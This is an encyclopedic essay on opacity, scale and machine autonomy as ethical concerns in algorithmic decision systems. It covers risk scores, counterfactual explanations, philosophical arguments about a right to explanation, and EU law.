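# Opacity, scale and autonomy as ethical concerns in machine learning systems

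## What opacity, scale and autonomy mean in a machine learning system

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from recorded examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Over the past two decades, courts, employers, lenders, advertisers and armed forces have used such software to estimate what people will do and to act on the estimate. Scholars in philosophy, law and computer science have written extensively about what, if anything, is wrong with this, and they repeatedly discuss three properties of these systems. People often cannot find out why a system produced its result (opacity). One system may assess millions of people (scale). Some systems act without any person deciding the particular case (autonomy, in the engineering sense).

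Opacity, scale and autonomy all existed before computers. A tax office, for example, can refuse to explain its decisions to an entire country. Software makes all three easy to produce, and machine learning adds a different kind of opacity, because even the people who built the system may be unable to explain what it did.

### From past cases to a score

In a hypothetical example, a county wants to estimate which defendants will miss their court date if released before trial. Clerks go through several thousand old cases and record three facts about each defendant: how many court dates the person had missed before, whether the person was under 25, and whether another charge was pending. They also record whether the person came to court. *Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2016) defines a model as an abstract representation of some process. The county's model consists of four numbers: a weight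 for each of the three facts and a starting value.

Training is the search for those four numbers. The software starts with all of them at zero, which gives every defendant a 50 percent chance of missing court. It then takes a past case, such as a 22-year-old with two missed dates and no pending charge who failed to appear. The estimate was 0.5 and the outcome was 1, so the error is 0.5. The software changes each weight by a tenth of the error times the value of the corresponding fact. The weight on missed dates rises by 0.10, and the weight on youth and the starting value each rise by 0.05. The weight on pending charges does not change, because this defendant had none. The estimate for the same person rises to 57 percent. The software repeats this process over all the cases many times, until further changes stop reducing the total error.

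Suppose it ends with the weights below. Two new defendants come before the court.

| | Weight | Defendant A | Defendant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Missed court dates | 0.8 each | two: +1.6 | one: +0.8 |
| Under 25 | 0.5 | yes: +0.5 | no: 0 |
| Another charge pending | 0.7 | no: 0 | yes: +0.7 |
| Sum | | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Estimated chance of missing court | | 52% | 38% |

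The last row gives the risk score, an estimate calculated from the sum *s* with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A score has no effect until someone decides how to act on it. If the county sets a threshold of 50 percent, it holds A and releases B. If it sets the threshold at 35 percent, it holds both, even though nothing about B has changed. The choice of threshold depends on how many people who would have come to court officials are willing to lock up in order to catch those who would not, and data alone cannot determine that. Some institutions instead rank people and fill a fixed number of places from the top, as an employer with ten jobs does. The number of people selected can rise or fall with the scores under a threshold, but not when the number of places is fixed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) bases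 part of its defence of shared hiring algorithms on this difference.

Washington, D.C., used a real system of this kind to evaluate its teachers. According to O'Neil, the school district fired 206 of them in 2011 because their evaluation scores fell below a minimum. One was Sarah Wysocki, whose principal thought highly of her. Half of her evaluation came from an algorithm's estimate of how much she had improved her pupils' test results. She suspected that some of those pupils had arrived with inflated marks from a school where investigators later found an unusual number of erasures on the test papers. The district never learned whether it had dismissed the right people, because a dismissed teacher produces no further results to check. The imaginary county would have the same problem. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the records used for the next round of training would not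 show whether the detention was necessary.

People also make judgements long before they set the threshold. The clerks picked three facts out of hundreds and chose to predict missed court dates, although some people miss court because they cannot get a day off work. Because of choices like these, O'Neil calls models "opinions embedded in mathematics".

### What changes with millions of weights

Anyone can redo the sum for Defendant A and see that the two missed dates account for most of the total. Many current systems are neural networks, whose results can't be explained this way. A neural network passes its inputs through layers, each of which computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple function to each sum and hands the results to the next layer. Training still means adjusting weights to reduce error, but there may be millions or billions of them, and no single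 weight belongs to "missed court dates". That fact affects the result through thousands of weights that also carry the influence of everything else. Someone could check every multiplication and still not know which facts in the case determined the result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in its 2026 revision, calls this situation, in which even expert programmers do not know which patterns in the data the system has picked up, "standard opacity". It also reports suggestions of an "essential" opacity that nobody could remove even in principle. Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues point out in *The Ethics of Algorithms* that people who cannot follow each logical step can still change the training settings and compare the outputs. Developers can learn how the system tends to behave this way, but the person whose application failed still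 gets no explanation.

### Definitions

*Opacity* is the condition in which a person with an interest in a system's output cannot find out how or why the system produced it. A system can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another, and even a simple system can be opaque. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised, or LSI–R, is a questionnaire for prisoners in which each answer is given points according to how closely it correlates with reoffending. The points are simply added up, and the total puts the prisoner in a high, medium or low risk group. Yet O'Neil writes that prisoners cannot see how their answers produce the score, because the scoring method is hidden from them. Secrecy is one of the sources of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified in 2016, along with lack of technical training and the complexity of the models themselves.

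*Scale* is the number of people and decisions that one system, or several systems with shared parts, affects. O'Neil counted at least 24 US states that used the LSI–R. Scale also grows when a system affects more areas of the same person's life. A credit score designed for lenders may come to affect whether someone gets a flat, a job or a car. Separate organisations can also end up relying on the same software, which critics call algorithmic monoculture.

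*Machine autonomy* means that a system carries out a task without a human deciding each case. It does not imply free will or moral agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this autonomy as relative and a matter of degree, depending on how far a system operates outside human control. It distinguishes this from the stronger notion that philosophers treat as the basis of responsibility and personhood. Tsamados and colleagues instead consider a system wholly or partly autonomous in so far as it derives its results from data, which they think makes those results "non-deterministic". This definition seems a poor guide to the ethical question. The weights in the county's model came from data, but the finished model gives Defendant A 52 percent every time, and the judge still has to decide.

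*Personal autonomy*, as distinct from machine autonomy, is a person's ability to form and act on their own reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces its several versions to the ideas of self-government and self-determination. One version is Kant's, in which a rational will gives itself its own law. Writers on algorithms usually worry about personal autonomy when software tailors what each person sees. According to the Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, tailoring goes wrong when it steers someone toward a choice that reflects a third party's interests above their own. Tsamados and colleagues add that people lose autonomy when they understand little of the algorithms around them and cannot appeal the results. Machine autonomy can conflict with personal autonomy, but it does not have to. A lift door has machine autonomy without threatening anyone's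 self-government, and a salesman can manipulate a customer without using a machine.

Machine autonomy comes in degrees, which depend on the human's role. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person approves the action, as when a judge must sign each detention order. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself and a person can only intervene, as when software issues the orders and a clerk has an hour to cancel each one. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody approves or watches. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that these phrases are prominent in military guidance on weapons.

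Labels such as "human in the loop" describe a procedure, and a person can follow the procedure while contributing little to the decision. A judge who signs 200 orders in an afternoon is in the loop every time but has little time to consider each order. In a decision-support system, software recommends and a person formally decides. The obvious worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are officially still always humans in the loop in war, but using AI to identify targets reduces what they contribute, especially when speed is crucial.

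### One property without the others

Opacity, scale and autonomy are separable, though discussions of AI often run them together because the most troubling systems have all three. Suppose the county printed its four numbers as a points table and every court in the country adopted it. The table would have enormous scale, but it would not be opaque, because any defendant could add up the points, or autonomous, because judges would still decide. A landmine is autonomous in the sense that it kills without a human decision in the particular case, but it involves no machine learning and its mechanism is well understood. If a museum uses a huge neural network once to assess whether a painting is genuine, and the curator then makes up her own mind, the model is opaque but has neither scale nor autonomy.

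O'Neil mentions the smoke alarm as a good model with a single variable. Smoke alarms have both scale and machine autonomy, since they are installed in millions of homes and go off without human approval, yet hardly anybody objects to them. The problem with the systems people do object to must therefore depend on what the system decides, about whom, and what those people can do about it, not merely on its scale and autonomy.

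### Courts, advertising and war

American courts use risk scores that estimate how likely a person is to be rearrested, miss court or do harm. Besides the LSI–R, the best known is COMPAS, a commercial product. Both treat the criminal records of a person's friends as evidence about that person. The same score can serve different purposes. When O'Neil wrote, Rhode Island used the LSI–R only to choose prisoners for programmes against reoffending, whereas judges in Idaho and Colorado used it to guide their sentences. These scores have scale and are often opaque to defendants, mainly because of secrecy. They have little machine autonomy, because a judge decides each case, at least formally.

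An advertising platform has all three properties. An advertiser sets a budget and describes an audience, and the platform's software then chooses which advertisement to show each time somebody opens a page. No employee could approve every choice, and neither the advertiser nor the viewer can see why the software made it. Software may also generate the audience categories themselves. Tsamados and colleagues recount that ProPublica journalists found Facebook's system offering advertisers an audience labelled "Jew hater", with more than 2,200 members. The company replied that algorithms had generated the category from users' responses and that it had never intended such a use. Advertising also raises the question of personal autonomy most directly, because the whole system is meant to influence what people choose.

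Military targeting systems are harder to classify because the term covers very different things. Some are programs that search surveillance data and propose targets to an officer. Others are weapons that select and attack targets themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such weapons already exist for easily identified targets such as missiles, vehicles and ships. An interceptor that fires at incoming missiles by fixed rules is autonomous but may have no learned component. A trained model that ranks thousands of people for an officer's approval has scale and opacity but keeps a human in the loop. The people it lists are less likely than a defendant to learn why they were selected.

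### Two maps of the debate

Two works from 2016 gave this debate much of its vocabulary. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, wrote for the general public about models she called "weapons of math destruction". Such a model is opaque, or even invisible, to the people it concerns, can grow to cover very many of them, and works against their interests. She calls these three criteria opacity, scale and damage, and applies them flexibly. She includes models that are still small but look ready to grow, and models that help some people while hurting others.

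O'Neil's list does not include machine autonomy. In her leading examples, people hold the power to act but have chosen to limit their own discretion. She writes that the school district had no choice but to fire Wysocki because of her score, but the district had adopted the rule itself. Damage differs from the other two criteria because it is a judgment about results, so a collection of harmful opaque systems cannot by itself establish that opacity caused the harm. Her case against the LSI–R shows the difficulty. O'Neil holds that a prisoner's family and neighbourhood should not affect sentencing at all. If she is right, publishing the weights would not reduce the injustice.

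The other map is an academic one by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues. They started from what an algorithm does, which is to turn data into evidence for a conclusion that prompts an action, and sorted the things that can go wrong into six concerns. Three are epistemic because they concern the quality of the evidence. The evidence may be *inconclusive*, as when a correlation across thousands of defendants has to justify holding one of them. It may be *inscrutable*, when nobody can follow how the data led to the conclusion; opacity belongs here. Or it may be *misguided*, because the records were bad to begin with. Two concerns are normative and bear on the action and its effects. *Unfair outcomes* can arise even from sound evidence. The Council of Europe, which adapted the map, notes that an action can be discriminatory solely through its effect on a protected group. *Transformative effects*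 are changes in how people understand and organise the world, and threats to personal autonomy and privacy come under this heading. The sixth concern, *traceability*, is both epistemic and normative. It is the difficulty of finding out what caused a harm and who should answer for it. Some philosophers infer from this difficulty that there are "responsibility gaps" where nobody can fairly be blamed.

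In 2021 Tsamados and colleagues, from the same Oxford research group, updated the map. They searched four databases for work published between November 2016 and March 2020, found 4,891 separate papers, selected 180 by title and abstract, discarded those that were off topic, and reviewed the remaining 118 in full. They concluded that the six categories had "withstood the test of time". But their search terms, such as traceability, fairness, autonomy and discrimination, largely followed the map's own headings, so the review is weaker support for the categories than it sounds. The only omission they acknowledged was the growing body of work on using algorithms for socially good ends.

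A larger omission is scale, which has no category of its own and was not among the search terms, although opacity and autonomy were. The closest the map comes is a remark that the "pervasive distribution" of algorithms can limit users' autonomy. It puts a faulty score used in one small county in the same place as the same score used in every court in the country. Machine autonomy is covered only slightly better. It appears mainly as something that makes responsibility harder to assign, so the map does not distinguish a system that needs a judge's signature from one that does not.

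## Philosophical arguments about opacity and the right to an explanation

Philosophers disagree about whether opacity wrongs anyone. Some hold that institutions owe people an explanation of any decision that seriously affects them. Others reply that judges and loan officers cannot fully explain their decisions either, or that a well-tested system needs no explanation. Much of the dispute depends on which kind of opacity a writer means. A prisoner scored with a secret points table has a different problem from an engineer who can see every weight in a neural network and still cannot say what rule it follows.

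### Kinds of opacity and their remedies

Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity in *How the machine thinks*. The simplest is secrecy, where a company or state hides its method. The remedy is disclosure, either to everyone or, if publication would help people game the system, to a court or regulator. The second is technical illiteracy, where the method is published but opaque to people who cannot read code. They need plain documentation, training, or somebody who can read it for them. The third comes from a mismatch between how a learned model works and how people reason. A person might describe a handwritten 9 as a loop on top of a stem, but a network can learn to recognise the digit using weights that don't correspond to any stroke a person would name. Neither disclosure nor education makes those weights meaningful. An institution facing this kind of opacity can switch to a simpler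 model, accept an approximate explanation, test the outputs for errors and bias, or keep machine learning out of the decision.

Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, argue that the best route to transparency varies from case to case. A general demand for transparency can therefore produce the wrong remedy, such as a published file of ten million weights. Opacity also has degrees. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that people could understand in principle but not in practice from systems that nobody is in a position to understand. For example, a model may have too many connections for a competent engineer to inspect in the time available, especially if the developer retrains it every few weeks. If a system can rewrite its own program while it operates,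 nobody may be able to establish afterwards what code was running.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and technical illiteracy and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that skilled people with full access to a system can still lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware with particular data. Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what function two standard software packages were supposed to compute, but they discovered coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a telescope carried by a balloon,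 and reading the code would not reveal the corruption.

The distinction matters for decisions about people as well as for telescopes. Suppose the county that scored its defendants with four published numbers detains a woman because a clerk entered a missed court date in her record that belonged to someone with the same name. She already has functional transparency, but it doesn't reveal the error, so she needs to see the data used in her own case. A defendant who objects to courts holding youth against anyone needs only the formula.

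### Explanation as a right of individuals

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the most developed argument that individuals have a claim to explanations. It begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the state arrests and executes without telling him the charge. He cannot obey rules he does not know, or contest a verdict whose basis nobody will state. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules. She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, justified because it prevents unacceptable results without imposing an intolerable burden.

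1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that hold power over them and that they cannot reasonably avoid.
2. Opaque decision-making threatens this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.

She concludes from these premises that people have a right to explanations from such institutions, whether the opacity comes from software or from an ordinary bureaucracy. The first premise limits this right, which applies to courts, welfare offices and lenders but not to the museum whose network assesses paintings. The interest includes having a say in the rules, planning how to satisfy them and getting mistakes corrected. Punishment, for example, is legitimate only if people had a chance to learn the rules and obey them.

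The third premise is less obvious, because people sometimes manage with only evidence that something went wrong. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment commission, although he had only the friend's tip and no explanation. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in his position would have done nothing. An applicant who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that employers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She needs the employer's reason for thinking the score relevant.

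The fourth premise leads to a dilemma, which Vredenburgh credits to a reviewer. Short, general explanations are cheap but may omit what a person needs, while detailed personal ones would cost institutions too much. She would require institutions to give a high-level statement of the rules and the reasons for them, along with general facts about what tends to produce the desired result, such as what helps people repay loans. Institutions would also have to provide free experts. Caseworkers used to fill this role in Indiana's welfare system. After the state automated its eligibility decisions, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask which document was missing.

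Her best evidence that a general rule can be enough comes from an Australian system for recovering welfare overpayments, commonly called Robodebt. The system treated a person's annual income as if it had been earned evenly through the year. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when they were on benefits. The system would spread the 26,000 dollars over 26 fortnights, calculate an income of 1,000 dollars for each fortnight on benefits, and issue a demand for repayment. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed explanation of their own case.

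However, Robodebt used a simple arithmetic rule that could be published, whereas a neural network has no such rule written down. For these systems Vredenburgh relies partly on techniques that build a simpler model with similar outputs, and she accepts that the simpler model will sometimes be wrong about the person who asks for an explanation. When the stakes are high and a decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, her right prohibits procedures so opaque that people have no opportunity to learn how to comply. She allows more abstract explanations when people compete for the benefits an institution hands out, provided that all the competitors are equally well placed to understand the criteria.

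### Explanation as a duty to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Software increases and concentrates this ability. Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify power. Those who hold it must also respect limits and fair procedures, which he calls legitimacy, and have a right to exercise it, which he calls authority and derives from the community's authorisation. He argues that both require the community to know how power is being used, because it cannot enforce limits it cannot check, and its authorisation means little if it cannot find out what it has authorised. He concludes that people who exercise power through a computer system must be able to explain the system to a reasonably competent citizen.

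To support the premise about secrecy, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a resident to pick up some litter. The town did appoint this constable, but the constable cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the attempt to confer authority failed. This seems right, but a public list of names would solve the town's problem without anyone needing to know how the computer generated its random numbers. The example therefore supports a duty to disclose who decides and under what rules, but it gives much less support to the claim that citizens must understand how a model works internally.

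Lazar has another argument for that stronger claim. Someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and does well by luck governs their own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. He thinks a community that relies on models its own scientists cannot understand is in a similar position. He also lists what an adequate explanation would include: the rules and the data, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, which people contributed to the outcome, and a record that traces their authority back to the public. Most of these items are available even for a neural network.

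The two theories differ on who may demand an explanation. Lazar holds that the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community, and that an institution can often meet it by explaining the whole system to the community's representatives. On this view, an army that uses AI against an enemy owes the enemy no explanation, but it does owe one, in a secure setting, to the representatives of the civilians it protects. Vredenburgh's theory gives the rejected applicant her own claim to an explanation, whereas Lazar's could be satisfied by a sufficient explanation to a parliamentary committee, even if the applicant never learned why she was rejected.

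### Contesting a decision

A simpler argument concerns the ability to appeal. People should be able to contest decisions that seriously affect them, but they cannot do so without knowing the grounds, which opaque systems do not give. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) accept that an appeal requires knowledge of the basis of the decision, although they are otherwise sceptical of complaints about opacity. Sarah Wysocki, the dismissed Washington teacher, for example, had only a suspicion about the inputs to her score.

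The second premise is too strong. A person with a receipt can show that a debt does not exist without knowing how the system generated it. American discrimination law also lets people challenge a hiring procedure based on its results. Vredenburgh notes that, as a rule of thumb, regulators treat a procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is 80 percent or less of the most successful group's. The employer then has to justify the procedure. The argument therefore shows only that people need some usable ground for a challenge, and the data and the rule are often enough. Vredenburgh also points out that an explanation cannot overturn a refusal of benefits without an appeals process, and that people need to be able to tell whether they should appeal.

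Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject the right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider several versions, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and one based on public reason, the idea that political power needs a justification citizens can accept. According to a summary from MINT Research, a group with which both are affiliated, they do not deny that explanations can be valuable, but they think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. The claim that it is unnecessary has some force against the argument from contestation, since an independent audit or a fresh decision by a human official may protect an applicant better than a statement of reasons. It has less force against Vredenburgh's point about planning, because applicants would not learn from an audit how to qualify next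 time.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues support some form of right to explanation and do not oppose transparency, but they object to demands from regulators and professional bodies for explanations of a system's internal workings. No one demands such explanations from people. The brain is largely a black box too, yet courts do not ask judges to explain their decisions in terms of neural activity. People are also often mistaken about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. A loan officer, for example, may decide in the first few seconds because an applicant is well dressed, and later sincerely cite the applicant's finances.

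People do provide practical reasons, usually a few sentences that identify the decisive factor and defend its importance. Zerilli and colleagues describe these using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour by treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires. For example, one can say that a chess program moved its queen because it "wanted" to protect its king, without mentioning its code. They argue that explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form, because people use reasons at this level to justify actions to each other. More technical detail may make a decision harder to understand.

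Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the argument like this:

1. People who make decisions are no more transparent than opaque AI systems that do the same job.
2. If that is true, critics are wrong to demand more transparency from opaque AI.
3. So the critics are wrong.

Hill attacks the second premise, which does look like the weaker one. If a new medicine causes no more side effects than the old one, that is a good reply to someone who wants to ban only the new medicine, but it does not show that the manufacturer should leave a removable side effect in place. Likewise, the comparison with people answers the complaint that machines are uniquely opaque, but it leaves open whether both should improve.

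The first premise is also open to doubt, because giving a reason commits a person to acting consistently with it. An official who says she refused an application because it was unsigned is then under pressure to refuse other unsigned applications and to accept this one once it is signed. By acting on her stated reason, she helps make it true. A sentence generated to describe a network's output does not constrain the network in the same way. Lazar replies differently, arguing that institutional explanations do not require officials to understand their own minds. A tribunal can show what evidence it admitted, which procedure it followed and whether it treated similar cases alike, even if the judge's private motives remain unclear.

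Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor reported the wrong angle, and automatic software pushed the aircraft's nose down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This description is accurate but useless to an investigator, who needs to know that the design depended on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that we should make decisions as transparent as we reasonably can, that algorithms are often easier to inspect than brains, and that people are responsible for algorithms because people design them. They conclude that machines should meet a stricter standard of transparency by default, though other considerations, such as the benefits of a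 powerful but opaque system, can override it.

The Boeing software, however, had no learned component, and engineers could explain its failure because the design was in their documents. With a neural network, people choose the data and the training method but not the individual weights, so the claim that we can design algorithms as we like is less true of the most opaque systems. This difficulty weakens the argument from responsibility less than the argument from ease of inspection. Although a bank has no say in how its loan officer's brain works, it is responsible for buying an opaque model when it could have bought a transparent one.

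There may also be a psychological reason for the double standard. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues believe people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. If they are right, this undermines the intuition that a human judge is transparent, but it does not affect an argument based on responsibility for design.

### Accuracy and trust in place of explanation

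In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already accepts opacity when the evidence of benefit is good. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium treats bipolar disorder is still uncertain. Some treatments based on plausible theories of mechanism have turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that when causal knowledge is incomplete, careful tests of accuracy matter more than the ability to explain, and that insisting on explanation could harm patients. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defends a related position called computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has no insight into the process.

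According to Lazar, the case for this view is that a patient choosing between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that works better for unknown reasons would take the one that works better. He replies that this choice is reasonable in medicine because researchers can measure the results in randomised trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. These conditions are often absent elsewhere. For example, a lender profits from some decisions that harm applicants, and courts cannot easily verify a risk score because nobody sees what the detained defendants would have done if released. London's argument is convincing for a cancer test that pathologists can check against biopsies, but much less convincing for bail decisions.

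Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that opaque AI resembles an expert more than an ordinary person, and that both sides of the double-standard debate therefore chose the wrong comparison. Most people cannot follow a structural engineer's reasoning, yet they sensibly drive over the bridges engineers design. In Ross's view, transparency is mainly a substitute for trustworthiness, so society may use an opaque system if it can establish trustworthiness by other means. She warns that requiring transparency could mean losing some of AI's benefits, since the areas where it could do most good, such as health and food production, are also those where people most demand insight into how it works.

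The comparison with an engineer's calculations is helpful, but it involves a different kind of opacity. The calculations are opaque to drivers because drivers lack training, which Burrell calls technical illiteracy. Other engineers can read them, find a mistake and give evidence against their author at an inquiry. When a learned model is opaque even to its developers, no group of colleagues can check its reasoning on everyone else's behalf. They can only check its results, so the argument again depends on good tests, as London's does.

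### How to compute a counterfactual explanation

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way to explain a decision without revealing the model's internal workings. A *counterfactual explanation* states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result. For example, someone refused a loan might be told, "You would have received the loan if your debts had been €6,000 lower."

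A hypothetical bank scores loan applicants by starting at −1.5, adding 0.05 for each thousand euros of annual income, subtracting 0.10 for each thousand euros of debt, and adding 0.20 for each year in the current job. It lends if the score is zero or more. An applicant earns €30,000, owes €10,000 and has been in her job for two years. Her score is −1.5 + 1.5 − 1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6, so the bank refuses. She needs another 0.6, which could come from a change in her income, her debt or her time in the job alone.

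To find the smallest change, the bank has to compare euros with years. A common method divides each change by how much applicants typically differ on that fact.

| Fact | Change that reverses the refusal | Typical difference between applicants | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 to €42,000 | €8,000 | 1.5 |
| Debts | €10,000 to €4,000 | €6,000 | 1.0 |
| Years in job | 2 to 5 | 2.5 years | 1.2 |

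The reduction in debt is the smallest change. If the sizes of several changes add up, no combination of changes can be smaller in a model like this one.

With a neural network nobody can solve for the answer by hand, so software searches for it. Call the applicant's data *x*, the altered data *x′*, the model's output *f* and the desired output *y′*. The software looks for the *x′* that minimises

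λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

The first term is large when the output is far from the desired one, and the second, *d*, is the total size of the changes. λ sets the balance between them, and the software raises it until the altered case reaches the desired output. Training adjusts the model's weights, but this search keeps them fixed and adjusts the applicant's data in small steps. It may stop at a nearby solution and miss one that requires a smaller change.

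All three rows of the table are true explanations of the same refusal. The debt row comes first only because of the scale. If applicants' debts typically differed by €3,000, the same reduction would have a size of 2.0 and the explanation would mention years in the job instead. This gives the bank some freedom to choose what the applicant hears. If part of her recorded debt belonged to somebody else, an explanation that mentioned only her income would be true but would hide the error she most needs to find.

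Counterfactual explanations can also be poor advice. According to the table, an income of €42,000 would be enough for the applicant to get the loan. If she changes employers to earn that much, her years in the job fall to zero and her score becomes −1.5 + 2.1 − 1.0 + 0 = −0.4, so the bank refuses her again. She could instead repay €6,000 with money from a relative whom the bank does not know about. That would get her the loan without making her any better able to repay it. For this reason, Vredenburgh wants institutions to explain what causes people to repay, and distinguishes her proposal from counterfactuals about the model.

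### Misleading explanations and Rudin's alternative

A counterfactual explanation is at least exactly true of the model, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it by entering the altered data. Other post hoc explanations, which use a second method to account for an opaque model's output, are only approximate. Creel discusses a well-known example, LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. If the model diagnosed flu, the weights show which symptoms seem to have mattered. But the weights belong to the simple sum, and the diagnostic network itself contains no such list of reasons. Altering the copies in a different way can also produce a different list.

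A simple substitute for a model can match most of its decisions and still hide the reasons for them. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone from three poor postcodes. An analyst who never looks at postcodes builds a substitute that refuses everyone with an income under €25,000, and the two agree in 90 cases out of 100. An applicant from one of those postcodes who earns €40,000 is among the other ten, and the substitute would conceal why she was refused. Developers can also conceal reasons deliberately. In 2020 Botty Dimanov and colleagues showed that developers could adjust a model so that popular explanation methods rated a sensitive attribute as unimportant, with little loss of accuracy and no real gain in fairness.

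In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any less accurate explanation must be wrong about some cases, and a person affected by a decision cannot tell whether it is wrong about hers.

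Rudin disputed the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. She argued that for data consisting of meaningful facts, such as age or number of convictions, the difference is often negligible once analysts have prepared the data well. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She expected such results because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and when there are many, at least one is likely to be simple. Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

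This is a strong case against opaque models in courts and lending. Its main limit is that it applies less well to photographs and recordings, where no single number means anything by itself and the most accurate systems are deep networks. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that justify a result by showing similar parts of known images, but nobody has an interpretable substitute for a large language model. Finding a good simple model can also take more computation and expertise than training a complicated one, and her argument from the number of good models shows only that a simple one probably exists. An interpretable model can also be unjust, as was the very simple points table that scored prisoners on their friends' criminal records.

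### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the European Union since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The phrase "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Whether these provisions amounted to a right to explanation was, as *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* puts it, "a matter of some legal controversy".

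Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute over the right to an explanation. In the first, the SCHUFA case of December 2023, a bank refused a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The agency would not disclose how it weighted the applicant's data, and maintained that it only supplied scores while the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither party would have had to explain anything useful, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and the agency would have fallen outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

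In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives such a person a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The ruling thus gives the applicant roughly what Vredenburgh asks for. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

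These rights still apply only to automated decisions, and the SCHUFA ruling leaves unclear exactly how much human judgement takes a decision outside Article 22. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further by covering decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. It applies to most of the areas in the Act's Annex III, including employment, credit, public benefits and law enforcement. A person who considers that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the right applies only if no other EU law already provides it.

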